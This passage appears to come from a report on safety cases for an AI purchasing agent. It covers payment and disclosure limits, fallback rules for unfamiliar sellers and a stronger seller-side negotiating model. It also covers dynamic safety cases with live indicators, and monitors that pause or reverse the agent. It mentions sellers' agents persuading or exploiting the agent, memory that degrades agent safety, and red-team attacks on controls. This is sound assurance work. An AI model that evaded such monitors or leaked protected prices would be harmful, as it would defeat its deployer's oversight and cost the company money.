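Every seller is either known or unfamiliar, so claims 2 and 3 together cover all of the agent's deals. Claims 1 and 4 apply to both groups and do not depend on how sellers behave, so the limits on payments and disclosures remain in place even if new sellers undermine claim 2.

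Claim 2 limits the ordinary losses that claim 1 would allow. If all 400 daily deals were with known sellers, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce an average of 0.4 bad deals a day. At $200 each, they would cost at most $80 a day on average, or $20,000 over 250 working days.

The company still has to justify accepting that rate, and it could do so by comparing the agent with its human buyers. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for a government system where GPT-4o replaced one of two people who scored suppliers' bids. The two reviewers' scores disagreed in 2.8% of cases when one reviewer was GPT-4o and in 3.0% when both were people. The test used only 200 synthetic cases, so the difference is less than half a case. The test also measured agreement, and two reviewers can agree on a bad supplier. The purchasing company would do better to compare how often its agent and its staff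 make bad deals when bargaining with the same sellers' agents.

The agent's memory could weaken claim 2 even if the sellers stay the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Shanghai AI Lab showing that particular experiences can degrade an agent's safety through its memory. The company could clear the agent's memory after each negotiation, but the agent would then forget which sellers had treated it badly.

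Claim 3 needs a rule for sellers the software cannot classify. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses the agent, reverses an action or calls a person when it detects a violation. When the result is inconclusive, the monitor only adds one to a counter. That would be too weak here because the agent could complete a purchase in the meantime. The company should therefore treat every unclassified seller as unfamiliar.

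Claim 4 does not rely on detecting a leak or stopping the agent afterwards. It is carefully worded because a seller might still work out the maximum price from the separate program's yes-or-no answers. A limit of three answers per agent would not be enough, since a firm trading under five names could get 15. The company should allow three answers per verified owner and none to unfamiliar sellers.

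The chief executive can accept the excluded risk in claim 6 on behalf of the company, but not on behalf of other buyers who might pay higher prices. The logs are evidence only that the agent has avoided one way of contributing to those higher prices.

### A stronger negotiating model arrives

Suppose that, 20 days into the 90-day period, another developer releases a model that bargains much better than any the company has tested. Sellers behind 30% of the agent's deals soon adopt it. Most of them state the new version, so the software treats them as unfamiliar, but sellers behind 2% of all deals switch without updating their statements. These figures are also illustrative.

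| Claim | Status | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Payment limit | Survives | Check whether sellers have found new ways to add charges |
| 2. Tested failure rate | Lapses for sellers using the new model; holds for the rest only if the company can tell them apart | Remove doubtful sellers from the known group and test the agent against the new model |
| 3. Fallback | Survives if the new model cannot pass as a tested one | Repeat the trials with imitators; provide enough staff |
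| 4. Disclosure | Survives as worded, but sellers may become better at working out the maximum price | Reduce the three answers to one until new tests are complete |
| 5. Working controls | Survives unless the new model can also exploit flaws in the controls | Run an extra drill and attack the controls using the new model |
| 6. Market-wide exclusion | Remains outside the case, though the risk may have grown | Ask the chief executive to reconsider the excluded risk |

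The sellers that state the new version account for 28% of deals, so an employee must now consider another 112 quotes a day, which takes 5.6 hours at three minutes each. The purchasing manager may be tempted to relax the rules, which would bring these sellers back before anyone had tested the agent against them. The standard form is especially important here, because a model that is good at persuading agents may also be good at persuading employees.

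The sellers that switched silently are the more serious problem for claim 2. They account for eight deals a day, and the company has no evidence about how its agent will handle them. If each of those deals lost $200, the company would lose $1,600 a day, or $16,000 if it took ten days to notice, even though claim 1 would still be true.

To restore claim 2 for the new model, the company needs another 3,000 clean negotiations, plus a red team that uses the model to look for weaknesses. If the agent passes, the company could begin with a small share of real orders, one of the staged deployment methods that Qi and colleagues recommend. If the agent fails, the company can leave these sellers on the fallback or retrain its agent. Retraining changes the agent under assessment, so the company must then repeat the tests with every known type of seller.

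### Dynamic safety cases

The company can respond only if someone notices the new model. A dynamic safety case links each claim to live measurements and lists in advance the changes that should prompt a review. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the idea for aviation in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015).

Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* describes a cycle in which engineers identify the main doubts about a safety case, monitor data on them, analyse what the data mean for each claim, and respond. Software can carry out some of the responses. In one example, the case assumes that air traffic stays below a certain density. If traffic exceeds that density, the software removes the parts of the argument that rely on the assumption. In another, the software gives an engineer an urgent task when confidence in a claim falls below a set level.

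According to Lee and colleagues, Cârlan and colleagues extended dynamic safety cases to frontier AI by linking claims to safety performance indicators and using software to help people revise the argument. Lee and colleagues' own template includes a pattern for systems that keep changing. After each update, the developer must show that it followed its change procedure, that the new version is no less safe than a comparable one, and that the indicators remain within limits set in advance. The template lists only updates to the system or its tools, so the purchasing company would have to add changes in sellers' agents as a reason for review.

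Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, define an indicator as a measurement with a threshold and a period or number of events over which to apply it. The purchasing agent might have these, again with illustrative figures:

| Indicator | When to act | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New models that sellers could use | Any release by a major developer | Test the agent against the model; check for sellers that have switched silently |
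| Prices in live deals, compared with weekly test negotiations | 3% worse over one week | Move the affected sellers to the fallback and investigate |
| Deals with unfamiliar sellers | More than 20% in one week | Review the test population and staffing |
| Changes to limits or skipped approvals | Any change | Recalculate claim 1 and repeat the drill for claim 5 |
| Confirmed bad deals with known sellers | Five in any 1,000 negotiations | Suspend automatic purchases |

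The last indicator is lagging, meaning it reveals harm that has already happened. The others are leading indicators and may give earlier warning, although live prices can also worsen because the agent is already overpaying.

Denney and Pai use a self-steering aircraft to show why a company should not wait for an accident. A neural network guides the aircraft along the runway, and a safety control is supposed to disengage the network when it makes a serious error. The control worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. In their example, operators then relax the control to move aircraft off the runway faster, and the control fails in four of the next ten taxi operations. Its combined estimated success rate is (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or about 71%.

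When Denney and Pai recalculate with the new data, the probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but the risk stays in the same category. If operators also delay emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original and above the permitted level. The probability can rise this much without any aircraft leaving the runway, so a clean accident record would be misleading.

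Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening of controls practical drift, and distinguish it from changes in the environment. For example, a manager who raises the agent's $200 limit to save time would cause practical drift, while another developer's model changes the environment. The company can find its own changes in its records, but has to infer many of the sellers' changes from their effects.

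### Problems with live indicators

Lee and colleagues warn that live data can produce more evidence than people can review. If the company tracks 20 indicators, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on any working day, it should expect about 50 false alarms a year, and employees may start to ignore them. The company could limit the problem by monitoring only what would change a claim or an action.

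Revising the argument is also laborious. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change to a safety case requires many others. It adds that standards require these revisions but offer little advice on how to make them. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, report that engineers still trace the effects of changes mostly by hand. They built a prototype that automatically re-evaluates a case using live data, and applied it to an underwater vehicle. The prototype could help the company find claims that depend on an outdated test, but someone would still have to judge whether a new test was good enough.

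Lee and colleagues also identify a lack of common standards and reliable automation for dynamic safety cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Singapore's framework for agents calls for checks after deployment that an agent is unaffected by "model drift or other changes in the environment", but a company following the framework would still have to decide which changes to measure and how large a change should trigger a review. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which applies the method to robots that work alongside people, reports that practical applications remain scarce.

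Even a well-chosen indicator can react too late. The agent spends about $80,000 in a five-day week. If sellers' prices rise by 0.5% a week relative to the test negotiations, they take six weeks to reach the 3% threshold, and the company overpays by about $6,000 in the first five. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

Leaks may have no useful indicator, because the company may never discover them. Months without a reported leak would therefore add little support to claim 4. The company has to rely on inspecting its data flows and testing with planted values, before release and whenever it changes what the agent can read or send.
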